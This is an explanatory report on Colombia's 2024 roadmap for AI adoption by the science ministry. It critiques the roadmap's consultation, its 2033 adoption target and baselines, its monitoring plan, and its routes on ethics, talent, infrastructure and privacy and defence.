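# Colombia's 2024 roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of artificial intelligence

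## How the roadmap was drafted and consulted on

Colombia's roadmap for artificial intelligence (AI) is a government planning document for 2024 to 2033. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MinCiencias) wrote it and presented it in Bogotá on 12 February 2024. It sets a national target for AI adoption and proposes 130 measures, which the ministry calls innovation routes, across five areas: ethics and governance; education, research and innovation; data and organisations; innovative and emerging industries; and privacy, cybersecurity and defence.

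The roadmap has two official titles, one referring to the "ethical and sustainable adoption" of AI and the other to its "development and application". *Roadmap for the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Colombia* (2025), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is about the same document.

The roadmap's history also involves the Ministry of Information Technologies and Communications (MinTIC), which runs digital policy, and the National Planning Department (DNP), which prepares national policies and submits them to the National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES). A policy that the council approves becomes a numbered CONPES document. Until then it is only a draft, according to a footnote in CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), an August 2024 version of the later national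 AI policy. The roadmap had not gone through this procedure when MinCiencias presented it, so it was one ministry's document, and its authority depended a good deal on who had helped to write it and who had agreed to it.

### Earlier texts and the mission method

In the roadmap, MinCiencias names the work on which it builds:

- The International Mission of Wise Persons (Misión Internacional de Sabios) of 2019–2020 was a panel of Colombian and foreign scholars who advised the government on science, education and innovation.
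- CONPES 3975 of 2019 is the national policy for digital transformation and AI.
- CONPES 4069 of 2021 is the national policy for science, technology and innovation for 2022 to 2031.
- The Ethical Framework for AI, which the government published in March 2021 according to Universidad Externado de Colombia (2025), contains recommended principles aimed mainly at the public sector.

The ministry also lists the recommendations on AI ethics from UNESCO and the OECD. The list omits an obvious predecessor, the mission of AI experts that the previous government launched on 21 October 2021 to help establish a forward-looking roadmap for the technology (Misión de Expertos en Inteligencia Artificial, 2022). The 2024 document was therefore at least the second attempt in three years at an AI roadmap. Viviana Vanegas Barrero, the DNP's director of digital development, took part in the expert mission and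 also spoke at the 2024 launch.

MinCiencias based its method on its own 2023 guide to drawing up roadmaps for "mission-oriented" research and innovation policies. In an induction presentation, MinCiencias (2024) defines these as policies that use frontier knowledge to reach specific goals, create markets, and steer the whole research and innovation system towards particular social challenges. This is more ambitious than the usual economic rationale for public research spending, which is that the state should fund what markets underfund. The ministry was already applying the idea elsewhere. MinCiencias' *Informe Rendición de Cuentas 2023* (2023), an accountability report from that November, lists "bioeconomy and territory" among the missions, with the aim of strengthening value chains for bio-based products and services.

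AI fits this scheme a little awkwardly. A mission is supposed to start from a social problem and then look for the knowledge to solve it, whereas an AI roadmap starts from a technology and looks for places to use it. MinCiencias nonetheless followed the template closely. It describes six stages:

1. Scope: the ministry defines a challenge and a mission, and gets decision-makers to commit to them.
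2. Baseline: it analyses the current state of AI in the country and gathers the scientific and technological evidence.
3. Vision and goals: the participants work out a shared vision, from which the mission's goals and objectives follow.
4. Innovation routes: they select the lines of work that should contribute to the mission.
5. Policy routes: they design a map of policies, with an action plan and a governance scheme to carry it out.
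6. Policy learning: as implementation proceeds, the ministry reflects on what is happening and adjusts course.

The roadmap's chapters follow much the same order, from scope and baseline through the mission and routes to an action plan and monitoring. The sixth stage is the only one that must happen mostly after publication.

### The drafting team and the invited reviewers

MinCiencias describes the drafting as "co-creation" with public and private actors and civil society. The roadmap's credits list a core team of four from the ministry's Directorate of Technological Development and Innovation: Emiro Javier Tovar Martínez, who led the AI team, and three AI specialists. Above them were the directorate's head, the ministry's chief legal adviser, two vice-ministers and the minister, Yesenia Olaya Requene.

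Sixteen named experts then commented on the text, eight from universities, three from the private sector and five from the public sector. They included Fabio González Osorio, who directs a machine-learning research group at the Universidad Nacional, and Juan David Gutiérrez Rodríguez, who studies AI and public policy at the Universidad de los Andes. Gutiérrez had co-written one of the roadmap's sources, a database of 113 automated decision systems in Colombian public bodies.

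MinCiencias matched each expert to one or more of the five areas, but coverage was uneven. The table of experts lists 13 of the 16 under data and organisations, nine under ethics and governance, nine under education and research, and eight under innovative industries. Only two are listed under privacy, cybersecurity and defence, and both worked in the public sector. An expert from outside the public sector would arguably have been most useful in this area, because it includes the security forces' use of AI.

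The ministry also lists 12 bodies whose representatives took part:

- five from elsewhere in the government: the Presidency, the Foreign Ministry, the DNP, the Education Ministry and MinTIC;
- five directorates of MinCiencias itself;
- two industry associations: the Colombian Chamber of Informatics and Telecommunications (CCIT) and the Latin American Internet Association (ALAI).

Five of the 12 bodies on the list are MinCiencias's own departments, which makes the list look broader than it is. Of the other seven, only two are from outside the state, and both represent companies. MinCiencias writes that it also sought the opinion of civil society, and it presents the 12 as examples, so others may have taken part. But the list includes no civil society organisation, and none of the 16 experts is listed under civil society either.

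A separate high-level committee of AI experts came too late to shape the roadmap. In January 2024, MinCiencias (2024) invited applications for the committee, which would advise the government on policy. Applications closed on 26 January, 17 days before the roadmap's launch, and at the launch the ministry said it was still setting up the committee.

### The citizen consultation

MinCiencias also consulted the public on the draft. It asked whether the mission was relevant, what people thought of the problems and objectives it had identified, how likely the innovation routes were to be carried out, and what impact they would have. Seventy-three people replied. The ministry writes that the respondents ensured an "amplia diversidad" (wide diversity) in gender, academic studies, profession and level of experience with AI, and it published the figures so readers can check this.

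Fifty-four respondents (74%) were men, 18 (24.7%) were women, and one chose "other".

The respondents were even less varied in education. One had gone no further than secondary school, 15 had a first university degree, and the remaining 57 (78%) had a postgraduate qualification. Of those 57, 22 reported a doctorate or postdoctoral training.

The ministry called the exercise a citizen consultation. Of its respondents, 57.5% came from academia, 24.7% from companies and business associations, 11% from public bodies and 4.1% (three people) from civil society organisations. One respondent was in the category for ordinary citizens.

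The claim about experience is harder to judge, because the ministry reports the areas in which people considered themselves expert but not their level of expertise. Nearly 80% chose education, research and innovation. Privacy, cybersecurity and defence again came last, at 19.2% (about 14 people).

Ethnicity was not among the four kinds of diversity that MinCiencias claimed, but it is a fair measure of the consultation because the ministry's own plan for the roadmap gave ethnic groups a role. The plan sorts stakeholders into eight categories. Under civil society it lists the traditional authorities of Indigenous reserves, the community councils of Black communities, Rom groups and peasant communities, along with social movements, consumer organisations and artists. The ministry expected them to help identify problems, propose solutions, monitor policies and keep bias against their groups out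 of the data. Among the respondents, 91.5% belonged to no ethnic group. The percentages fit a base of 71 answers, which suggests that two people skipped the question. On that base, six respondents belonged to an ethnic group: one Indigenous person, one Raizal (from the Afro-Caribbean people of the San Andrés archipelago) and four who described themselves as Black, Afro-Colombian or Afro-descendant. Nobody identified as Rom, and the ministry reports no figure for peasants.

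In the stakeholder table, MinCiencias also placed civil society under innovative and emerging industries, beside the same list of interested parties as for the financial sector: the trade ministry, manufacturers, investors and chambers of commerce. It matched ethics and governance to policymakers, though one might expect an Indigenous authority with views on bias to appear there. These placements may only reflect careless copying between rows. Even so, it is hard to find a point in the process at which the communities in the table had a defined role.

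The replies still have some value. A long technical document will mostly attract specialists, and the ministry reports that it received technical suggestions and proposals for new routes. Turnout was also low outside AI, with a consultation on the mission-oriented policies that same winter drawing 53 completed forms. The problem is the claim of diversity, and the ministry's own later meetings are a good standard for judging it. Between 19 April and 10 May 2024, it held meetings in 13 cities, from Tumaco on the Pacific coast to the island of San Andrés, to prepare the CONPES document. MinCiencias' *Informe de los Diálogos Regionales en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) gives the attendance.

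| | Roadmap consultation | Regional dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 3,173 |
| Men | 74% | 61% |
| Women | 24.7% | 39% |
| No ethnic group | 91.5% | 87% |
| Academia | 57.5% | 51% |
| Business | 24.7% | 16% |
| Public bodies | 11% | 15% |
| Civil society | 4.1% | 13% |

The percentages for the dialogues are calculated from the ministry's headcounts, and the sector categories do not match exactly because the dialogues had no separate category for ordinary citizens. The meetings also had a different purpose, with participants writing on sticky notes what they knew about AI and which local problems it might help with, rather than rating a finished draft. Still, the dialogues reached a more varied public on every line of the table, yet MinCiencias was far more critical of who took part. It noted a gender disparity in a group that was 61% male and described several ethnic groups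 as underrepresented. By that standard, the 73 respondents to the roadmap were not a diverse group.

### What is known of the preliminary version

The roadmap gives no dates for the draft or the consultation. illuminem's *Roadmap for ethical and sustainable adoption of artificial intelligence*, an undated summary of a note by the law firm Dentons, confirms that MinCiencias released a preliminary version and was still taking comments on it. Since the ministry worked from a 2023 guide, that version probably appeared in 2023 or the first weeks of 2024.

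MinCiencias counted 73 respondents for the roadmap. It counted 53 forms in the consultation on mission-oriented policies, which ran from 29 December 2023 to 22 January 2024. There is no evidence that the two were connected, so those dates may not apply to the roadmap.

It is also hard to tell how much the comments changed the roadmap. The preliminary version already had the same five areas as the final one. MinCiencias credits respondents with improvements and ideas for additional routes, but its account of the consultation describes who they were and not how they rated the mission or the proposals.

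Under a 2017 Colombian government guide to public consultation, authorities should publish the contributions they receive, respond to them, though not necessarily one by one, and assess how well the consultation went (Camacho Gutiérrez, 2022). The guide covers the making of regulations, and a roadmap is not a regulation. In her report for Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation, Lucía Camacho Gutiérrez argued that the same standards should cover AI strategy documents, because the government was steering policy through texts that fitted no recognised legal type. She reviewed earlier Colombian AI documents and found that consultation had amounted to collecting written comments, and that the experience had discouraged some participants from trying again.

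Her report predates the roadmap, so it does not cover this consultation. But according to the published account, MinCiencias repeated part of the pattern by thanking people for their comments in general terms. It is unclear whether any participant or digital rights group published a response to the preliminary version, or whether the ministry answered one. The criticism on record came later and concerned the draft CONPES policy. In August 2024, Fundación Karisma, with Gutiérrez and others, objected that civil society had less than one working week to comment on that draft. Gutiérrez had been one of the roadmap's 16 experts, so at least one of them was unhappy with the wider process.

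### The launch and the "living document"

MinCiencias presented the roadmap at a morning forum in the Science and Technology building of the Universidad Nacional in Bogotá. The programme, MinCiencias' *Lanzamiento de la Hoja de Ruta en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), scheduled a half-hour introduction by the minister, a 45-minute panel on the roadmap's content and 15 minutes of questions. The panellists were Vanegas Barrero of the DNP; Saúl Kattan Cohen, the presidential adviser on digital transformation; and two academics, González Osorio and Carlos Cobos Lozada. The panel included no outsiders, since both academics had reviewed the draft.

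A second panel, on regulating AI, included two more of the 16 experts, Gutiérrez and Andrés Aguilera Castillo. It also included Juan Diego Castañeda, acting director of Fundación Karisma and the day's only speaker billed as representing civil society. Castañeda had helped review Camacho Gutiérrez's report on failed consultations. The ministry was evidently willing to share a stage with a likely critic, but it did so after the text was finished and on the panel about legislation.

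In its press release *Colombia ya cuenta con una Hoja de Ruta en Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), MinCiencias called the roadmap a strategic document to guide government policy and announced that it would seek a CONPES document to put the proposals into effect. The ministry wanted the roadmap to be a "documento vivo" (living document) that officials would keep evaluating and adjusting as the technology changed and new uses appeared. This continuing revision is the sixth stage of the method, policy learning, and it could in principle have made up for a thin consultation by giving people who missed the first round a later chance to be heard. There is little sign that the ministry reached this stage. In December 2025, nearly two years after the launch, the OECD entry still recorded no evaluation of the roadmap.

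## The 2033 adoption target and how progress would be measured

The roadmap's mission is that by 2033, 50% of Colombia's organisations will have adopted AI and will be using it responsibly, ethically and sustainably. MinCiencias adds one specific objective for each of the five areas:

1. Ethics and governance: get Colombians to understand and trust AI, by ensuring that 100% of applications protect privacy and are transparent, responsible and fair.
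2. Education, research and innovation: raise the participation of women and underrepresented groups in AI by 50%.
3. Data and organisations: bring 100% of data governance in AI under ethical and legal principles.
4. Innovative and emerging industries: increase AI adoption in 50% of companies and government sectors.
5. Privacy, cybersecurity and defence: develop AI solutions to social, economic and environmental problems. This objective has no number, and it doesn't mention privacy, cybersecurity or defence.

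The numbers are less precise than they look. The fourth objective nearly repeats the mission but applies to companies and "government sectors" rather than organisations. MinCiencias doesn't define a government sector or say how many of its bodies must use AI before the sector counts as having adopted it.

The second objective has no baseline, because MinCiencias gives no figure for women's share of AI work in Colombia. The closest statistic it cites, from Stanford University's AI Index, is that women earned 21.3% of new AI doctorates in 2021. A 50% rise would bring that share to about 32%, still far from parity.

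MinCiencias names low public understanding and trust as the problem behind the first objective. But it cites Stanford's finding that 64% of Colombians surveyed thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Both could be true, because people may like products they don't understand, but the ministry gives no figure for the low trust.

The mission sets two conditions, adoption and responsible use, but the ministry has a baseline only for adoption. In IBM's 2023 survey, which the ministry cites, 44% of the large firms exploring or using AI said they were developing ethical AI policies, and only 27% said they were reducing bias. If Colombian adopters were similar, only about 22% of organisations would be working on such a policy when adoption reached 50%.

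### The 21% baseline

MinCiencias justifies the target by calling 21% Colombia's "current" adoption rate. But in its own list of statistics, the ministry dates the figure to 2019, which made it at least four years old when the roadmap was launched. The ministry credits it to IBM's Global AI Adoption Index, a series of surveys that the polling company Morning Consult runs for IBM. The list also uses odd wording, giving Colombia 21% adoption "con respecto a" (with respect to) the other Latin American countries, which might not mean that 21% of Colombian firms used AI.

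The source of the number within IBM's work is unclear. The roadmap's references include the 2022 and 2023 editions of the index but nothing from 2019. IBM's *Global AI Adoption Index* (2023), the full report on large firms, includes results from October 2019, when 45% of IT professionals at such firms worldwide said their company had deployed AI. Its breakdown by market treats Latin America as one sample and gives no rate for Colombia. IBM's *Global AI Adoption Index 2021* (2021) also treated the region as one sample, made up of 1,000 businesses in six countries. IBM has sometimes released national figures, such as the 28% for Peru in Gadgerss' *El despliegue constante de IA continúa en Perú* (2022), so one for Colombia may exist. But MinCiencias doesn't give enough information to check it.

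Colombian statistics suggest a much lower rate than 21%. *La difusión de la inteligencia artificial en una economía emergente*, an Inter-American Development Bank study, combines three national surveys covering 12,765 industrial firms in 2019 and 2020. It found that 6% of manufacturers had adopted some form of AI. The 6% figure excludes shops and most services, so it doesn't directly refute the higher one.

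The roadmap also contains a better baseline than the one MinCiencias chose. In October 2022 the national statistics office, DANE, included questions on AI in its business survey, which covered more than 8,500 firms in commerce, construction, manufacturing and services. About 9% of the firms used at least one AI technology: 5.6% used AI to automate workflows or support decisions, 4.1% to identify objects or people in images, 3.7% to analyse written language and 3.1% to analyse data with machine learning. The firms named cost and lack of experience as the main barriers.

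MinCiencias describes these results at length in its chapter on the state of AI in Colombia but omits them when it sets the target. This is hard to justify, because the DANE figure is newer, specifically about Colombian firms, and the latest official adoption rate in the roadmap. A year after the launch, the new national AI policy, CONPES 4144 (CONPES, 2025), still described the country's capacity to develop and adopt AI as low.

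### The regional comparison

MinCiencias also argues that the 50% target is in line with the Latin American average, which it gives as 42%, and that meeting the target would make Colombia a regional leader. However, its own list gives 42% as the global figure and 47% as the Latin American one, which matches IBM's report.

The correct figure weakens the argument for leadership, because Colombia would be aiming for a 2033 rate only three points above what IBM had already found for the region in November 2023. But neither 42% nor 47% is a fair comparison for a target covering all organisations, because both figures are for firms with more than 1,000 employees.

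The ministry seems to have missed that the 42% adoption rate applies only to large firms, and IBM's publicity made this easy to miss. IBM's *Data Suggests Growth in Enterprise Adoption of AI* (2024), the press release that the roadmap cites, reports the 42% for large firms, but its note on methods describes the whole survey of 8,584 IT professionals at companies with more than one employee. MinCiencias copied the note. The 42% comes from the 2,342 respondents at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of the 6,242 at smaller companies, only 24% reported that their company had deployed AI. Weighting the two groups by their size gives a rate of about 29%. IBM's press release for Latin America, *Empresas de Latinoamérica aceleraron el uso de Inteligencia Artificial en 67%* (2024), also reports results for large organisations and then describes businesses "of all sectors and sizes" as moving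 from experiments to investment.

| Adoption rate | Who it describes | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | Colombia, type of firm not stated | 2019 | IBM, according to MinCiencias |
| 6% | Colombian manufacturers | 2019–2020 | *La difusión de la inteligencia artificial en una economía emergente* |
| 9% | Colombian firms in four sectors | October 2022 | DANE, according to MinCiencias |
| 24% | Firms with up to 1,000 employees, worldwide | November 2023 | IBM |
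| 42% | Firms with over 1,000 employees, worldwide | November 2023 | IBM |
| 47% | Firms with over 1,000 employees, Latin America | November 2023 | IBM |

Firm size probably explains much of the spread. Large companies have more money, data and technical staff, and MinCiencias notes that firms with fewer than ten employees face financial and organisational barriers to new technology. The choice of respondents also matters, because IBM surveyed managers who know about their company's IT, which leaves out businesses with nobody in such a role. IBM also asked broadly whether the company had adopted or explored AI in its operations, and let respondents decide what counted. DANE's results, by contrast, cover firms in general and refer to particular technologies.

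IBM's regional figure is also imprecise. It comes from a survey of 204 people in six countries, or about 34 Colombians if the sample was evenly split. For a random sample of 204, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. As proof of reliability, MinCiencias quotes the one-point margin for the global results. The changes between IBM's surveys are another reason for caution. Between April and November 2023, the rate for large firms in China fell from 66% to 50%, and the rate for Latin America rose from 40% to 47%. It seems unlikely that so many Chinese companies stopped using AI in seven months.

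### How fast adoption would have to grow

The baseline affects how demanding the target is. Going from 21% in 2024 to 50% in 2033 would mean gaining 29 percentage points in nine years, or about 3.2 points a year. Starting from 9% would mean gaining 41 points, or about 4.6 a year. If the number of organisations stayed the same, the number of adopters would have to grow by about 10% a year in the first case and 21% in the second.

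These calculations treat old figures as if they described 2024. The DANE survey took place a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the real rate in early 2024 was probably above 9% and the required pace somewhat lower. New technologies also rarely spread at a constant speed.

Even so, past growth gives little reason to expect an easy gain of 4.6 points a year. The adoption rate was 6% among manufacturers in 2019–2020 and 9% among firms in four sectors in 2022, which suggests a gain of roughly one point a year, though the two populations differ. IBM's series for large firms worldwide shows no growth, with rates of 45% in October 2019 and 42% in November 2023. The roadmap quotes global rates of 35% for 2022 and 42% for 2023, which can look like growth because the two figures cover different groups of firms. The 35%, which also appears in IBM's *Global AI Adoption Index 2022* (2022), must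 include smaller companies, since IBM's rate for large firms in April 2022 was 46%.

Limited digital access is another constraint. DANE found that 69% of firms used the internet and digital platforms, and only 14% invested in software and digital equipment. Unless more firms went online, nearly three in four connected firms would have to adopt AI for adoption to reach 50% of all firms.

How hard the target is also depends on what counts as adoption. MinCiencias describes technology adoption as accepting, integrating and using new tools, but it sets no threshold. Colombia could pass 50% well before 2033 with little government help if one employee using a free chatbot is enough, but 50% looks very ambitious if a firm has to build AI into its operations and show that it uses it responsibly. MinCiencias called the roadmap's objectives ambitious in its launch press release, but that is difficult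 to judge without a threshold.

### Colombia's place in the regional index

MinCiencias based its diagnosis of Colombia's weaknesses mainly on the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) created the index with support from several international organisations, including the UN's regional economic commission, CEPAL. The index scores countries on enabling factors such as infrastructure, data and talent; on research, development and adoption; and on governance.

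Colombia ranked sixth of 12 countries in the first edition, in 2023. Matching the scores in White & Case's *Leading Latin American countries in AI readiness* (2024) to the ranking puts Colombia at 47.62 out of 100, just behind Mexico (48.55) and far behind Chile (72.67).

From the index, MinCiencias took a list of problems:

- Internet connections are inadequate, with large differences in download speed.
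- Computing power is scarce, and investment in cloud services is weak.
- The available data has potential but has led to few concrete projects.
- There are no programmes to retrain workers, and AI skills are less common than in the rest of the world.
- Private investment in AI is low.

Most of these are findings about Latin America as a whole, which the ministry applied to Colombia. They are plausible there, but they don't show which problems hold Colombia back more than its neighbours. For Colombia itself, the ministry reports weaknesses in research, development, adoption and institutions.

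The index is also a poor measure of progress towards the 50% target. A country can rise in the ranking because its government passes a policy or its neighbours do worse, even if no more firms use AI. The index's method has also changed. According to CEPAL's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index* (2025), the first edition concentrated on enabling factors, the second added countries and gave more weight to adoption, and the third emphasises adoption and human capital. A change from Colombia's sixth place in 2023 could therefore reflect the new method as much as changes in the country.

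### The monitoring plan

MinCiencias planned to report on progress every six months, starting in June 2024 and ending with a report covering the period up to 30 December 2033. Five of the 20 reports were due by June 2026. The plan doesn't assign the reports to anyone, and the wider action plan also lacks budgets and responsible bodies.

The ministry published the roadmap before choosing its indicators, and the first step in the monitoring plan is to establish them for each objective. The roadmap also sets no interim targets, so a 2028 progress report would have no official figure to compare with. If adoption rose by the same number of percentage points each year to reach 50% in 2033, it would be about 34% in 2028 if it started from 21% in 2024, and about 27% if it started from 9%.

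Several of the proposed checks would not measure progress towards their objectives. For the first objective, MinCiencias proposes surveys of public trust, but establishing whether 100% of applications protect privacy and are fair would require a list of applications and a way to test them. For the third, it proposes regular reviews of research on ethical and legal frameworks, which would reveal little about how organisations govern their data. The proposals for the second are closer to the goal, since the ministry would monitor women's participation in training programmes and analyse the make-up of the AI workforce. It would still need a baseline to know whether participation had risen by 50%.

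The ministry proposes periodic reports on AI use in organisations to track the adoption target, but doesn't choose a survey. Repeating DANE's questions would be the obvious method, since the 2022 results could then serve as the baseline. Mixing sources would be risky because a change of survey could look like major progress or a collapse. The 12-point gap between the DANE and IBM figures equals almost four years of the growth needed from 21%.

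MinCiencias held its 2024 regional meetings to diagnose how well people in Colombia knew and used AI, so the account it published of them is not one of the half-yearly reports. The OECD's entry contains no evaluation, but the ministry may have written half-yearly reports that the OECD did not record.

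## Lines of action on ethics, talent, research and infrastructure

MinCiencias divides the roadmap's five areas into 26 themes and lists five numbered innovation routes under each theme, for a total of 130. A route is usually a single line, such as "optimisation of recycling centres", and the only explanation is a short paragraph about its theme.

In four of the areas, the ministry also gives each route a technology readiness level (TRL), a rating from 1 to 9 of how close a technology is to regular use. Roughly, a technology at level 2 is still a concept, at level 4 it works in a laboratory, at level 7 it is a prototype running in real conditions, and at level 9 it is in normal operation. The ethics routes have no ratings, although the title of their table mentions them.

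| Area | Themes | Routes | TRL range | Average TRL | Themes in the action plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and governance | 5 | 25 | none | none | 5 |
| Education, research and innovation | 5 | 25 | 2–7 | 4.5 | not stated |
| Data and organisations | 5 | 25 | 6–9 | 8.0 | 2 |
| Innovative and emerging industries | 5 | 25 | 4–9 | 6.2 | 3 |
| Privacy, cybersecurity and defence | 6 | 30 | 3–6 | 4.7 | 6 |

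The averages are simple means of the ministry's ratings. The last column shows how many themes the ministry kept in the action plan, which it drew up after the experts and the public had assessed the routes.

### Ethical principles and routes

The ministry took its ethics from the Ethical Framework of 2021, which has nine principles:

1. Transparency and explanation: people can get understandable information about how a system works and affects them.
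2. Privacy: organisations don't use personal information or build profiles of people without authorisation.
3. Human control: people keep control over a system's decisions, especially where the risk is high.
4. Security: systems don't endanger anyone's physical or mental integrity, and personal data stays confidential.
5. Responsibility: everyone in the chain, from designers to the organisations using a system, answers for its results.
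6. Non-discrimination: systems don't limit the rights of historically marginalised groups.
7. Inclusion: those groups take part in designing and evaluating systems.
8. Children's rights: the interests of children and adolescents take priority.
9. Social benefit: systems serve a clear social purpose, and the public sector doesn't use those that don't.

Each principle applies to data, algorithms and practices, meaning the conduct of the people and organisations involved. For human control, this works as follows:

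- Data: people set the criteria for collecting and processing it.
- Algorithms: they guide decisions and don't replace the person who makes them.
- Practices: no system deals with the public without human control, and a person can step into an automated conversation at any time.

If a benefits office used AI to rank applications, officials would have to choose the criteria for the data and make the final decisions. Applicants would have to be able to reach a person.

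The principle is looser than this example suggests. It requires full human control when an organisation first introduces a system, but later allows more autonomy, with people intervening only when results are undesirable. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that algorithms should only guide decisions. The ministry links the degree of control to risk, but doesn't say who would judge the risk.

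The Ethical Framework is also non-binding and carries no sanctions, according to *The Colombian case*, by Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio. Tamayo and Guio helped write the framework, so they have an interest in defending it, but the paper concedes that some of its principles are not "actionable" because they come with no method for carrying them out. It counts human control as actionable because that principle led to a national register in which public bodies describe their AI systems, the ethical risks and how they are addressing those risks.

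The register is one of the framework's eight practical tools, which also include algorithm assessments and data cleaning. MinCiencias presents its summary as covering all the framework's topics, but the summary leaves out the tools as a set and mentions only a few related measures, such as privacy impact analysis. The omission is serious because the tools were meant to address the complaint that ethical principles change little in practice.

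The 25 ethics routes partly fill the gap. The main ones are:

- regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test new products under supervision (route 3);
- research on rules for classifying high-risk systems (route 4);
- transparency for public algorithms and ethical audits of corporate ones (routes 6 and 7);
- a right to clear explanations (route 9);
- standards for ethical audits, a national body to support them and a register of their results (routes 16 to 18).

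Together, these proposals could become a working system of oversight. Officials would classify systems by risk, auditors would check the sensitive ones against a common standard, and the public could look up the results. But the routes are weaker than their headings suggest. Route 4 would produce research on high-risk criteria, which someone would still have to turn into rules. The national body would "support" audits, but the ministry doesn't propose giving it the power to demand access to a system or stop its use. The right to an explanation comes under a theme about ethical standards, with no proposed law to let people enforce it. The register would cover only systems already audited, so it couldn't replace the framework's register of algorithms.

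Sandboxes have the firmest basis, because Colombia already had some. A 2021 decree regulates them for innovative business models. That year, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, which enforces data protection, published its design for a sandbox on privacy in AI projects. Participating companies would receive advice but still have to obey data protection law. Muñoz and colleagues also describe a financial sandbox for testing deposits and withdrawals through cryptocurrency exchanges. The ministry doesn't say what the new sandboxes would test that these could not.

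### Talent and research

Colombia has strong reasons to train more specialists. MinCiencias cites a 2019 finding that only 13% of the country's registered research groups worked on the converging technologies behind the "fourth industrial revolution", and a survey in which 53% of manufacturing employees had no more than a secondary education. In *Scientific ecosystems and enablers of artificial intelligence*, a case study for the International Science Council, Zuluaga Ocampo counts about 4,500 researchers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in Colombia, compared with nearly 10,000 in Chile. Colombia spends 0.29% of its GDP on research and development, less than Brazil, Uruguay, Argentina or Chile.

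The ministry proposes bringing AI into the curriculum at every level of education, with new teaching materials, continuing training for teachers and specialised university chairs. For workers, it proposes an online learning platform, recognised certificates and subsidies.

On research, the roadmap proposes new centres, scholarships for doctorates at Colombian universities, and joint funds for universities, companies and the state. The ministry argues that training doctoral students in Colombia would strengthen local institutions and direct research towards local problems, so that the country could create technology as well as import it. Company partners for the joint funds may be hard to find, because only 7% of firms in the statistics office's 2022 survey did any research and development.

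The area's objective is to raise the participation of women and underrepresented groups in AI, but neither its 25 routes nor the descriptions of its themes mention them. A scholarship scheme could reserve places for women, but the ministry doesn't propose this. Adding training places alone could leave the proportions unchanged.

After the consultation, the ministry added ten education routes, without numbers or TRLs:

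- educational chatbots;
- AI for learning and assessment;
- intelligent tutoring systems;
- collaborative learning through dialogue, using language processing;
- exploratory learning environments;
- automated assessment of writing;
- AI support for reading and learning languages;
- collaborative learning with AI;
- a "double teacher" model that pairs a human with a virtual teacher;
- AI teaching assistants.

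The ten additions changed the area's emphasis. Most of the original routes would teach people about AI or build research capacity, while the additions all use AI to teach other subjects. The additions also overlap, since tutoring systems and automated marking are both examples of AI for learning and assessment. The list resembles a general catalogue of educational technology more than a set of responses to Colombian problems. It may plausibly have come from UNESCO's 2021 guide for education policymakers, which the ministry cites elsewhere, though the ministry credits the additions to experts and the public.

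The ministry says the guide covers the opportunities and risks of AI in education and the skills people will need, but the ten routes address only the opportunities. They don't deal with children's data, wrong answers from a tutoring system, or schools without the equipment to run one. The ministry had warned in an earlier chapter that unequal access to technology was already widening the gap between children.

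### Infrastructure

From the Latin American AI index, MinCiencias concluded that Colombia urgently needed computing infrastructure specifically for AI. But infrastructure has no area of its own, and the proposals are scattered:

- Research centres: route 31, in the education area, is to create infrastructure for them.
- Open platforms: route 34, in the same area, is to develop open technology platforms.
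- Data infrastructure: the ministry passes on a development bank's advice that governments should adopt a national data policy, and refers to a national plan from 2022.
- Data centres and cloud computing: the ministry calls it "relevant" to address both, at the end of a paragraph on continuous evaluation.

The ministry gives no figure for how much computing power the country needs. In its table of stakeholders, it expects only international bodies, such as foreign universities, cooperation agencies and lenders, to provide research infrastructure.

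The roadmap also takes no position on whether Colombia should build its own computing capacity or rent it. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2024) found Colombian academics divided on this in its assessment of the country's readiness for AI. Some thought cloud services made local supercomputers unnecessary, while others thought Colombia and the rest of Latin America would become irrelevant in AI without major local investment. UNDP warned that the disagreement could hold back investment. In the regional index, Colombia had scored only 30 of a possible 120 points for computing capacity, ranking seventh among 12 countries.

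Routes 31 and 34 treat infrastructure as part of research policy, and there is an argument for doing so. UNDP describes a technology centre from 2008 that had powerful computers for its time but achieved little of note because it had too few researchers to use them. A plan to buy machines could repeat that mistake if it ignored doctoral training. However, this doesn't explain why the ministry put data centres and the cloud in a paragraph about evaluation.

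The roadmap also has no route that addresses AI's own energy use or extends internet access, and both matter for "sustainable" adoption. The ministry writes that energy-inefficient AI would conflict with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and Zuluaga Ocampo cites a World Bank estimate that less than 13% of the rural population has internet access.

### Problems with the readiness levels

The TRL ratings are meant to show how mature each proposal is, but many of the proposals are not technologies. MinCiencias gives level 2 to AI scholarships and subsidies and to joint conferences for universities and companies, level 3 to doctoral scholarships, and level 7 to teacher training. For a technology, level 2 means that someone has formulated the concept but not yet tested it. The ministry may have been estimating to what extent such programmes already existed in Colombia, but it doesn't explain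 its method.

The ratings for actual technologies are also puzzling. Continuous earthquake monitoring gets level 3, though seismologists have done it for decades. That rating might refer only to monitoring with AI. A platform for predicting machine failures gets level 7, while a system for predictive maintenance of industrial equipment, which is nearly the same thing, gets level 6.

In the data area, 14 of the 25 routes are at level 9, including chatbots, demand forecasting and automated inventory control. The ministry still classes the whole area as research, development and innovation. If these technologies already work, companies probably need money and trained staff to adopt them more than they need new research. The ministry could have used the ratings to separate routes that need research funding from those that need help with adoption, but it didn't.

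### Privacy, cybersecurity and defence

The area for privacy, cybersecurity and defence has the most routes, at 30, but few of them fit its title. Twenty concern natural resources, waste, air and water quality, and urban planning, and five concern natural disasters. The other five concern surveillance and monitoring: smart cameras in public spaces, traffic monitoring, autonomous maritime surveillance, security in critical settings, and forest monitoring to detect fires.

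None of these 30 routes protects personal data. The nearest measure is privacy by design, route 52, which is in the data area along with the routes for detecting threats and preventing cyberattacks.

MinCiencias justifies the environmental emphasis by arguing that climate change can damage military infrastructure and monitoring equipment, and that drones and predictive models could help the authorities deal with illegal mining, logging and drug crops. This reasoning fits forest surveillance and flood warnings, but hardly a recycling app. The ministry also discusses autonomous weapons and who would be responsible if one attacked the wrong target. It lists seven ways Colombia's armed forces might use AI, but no route sets limits on any of them.

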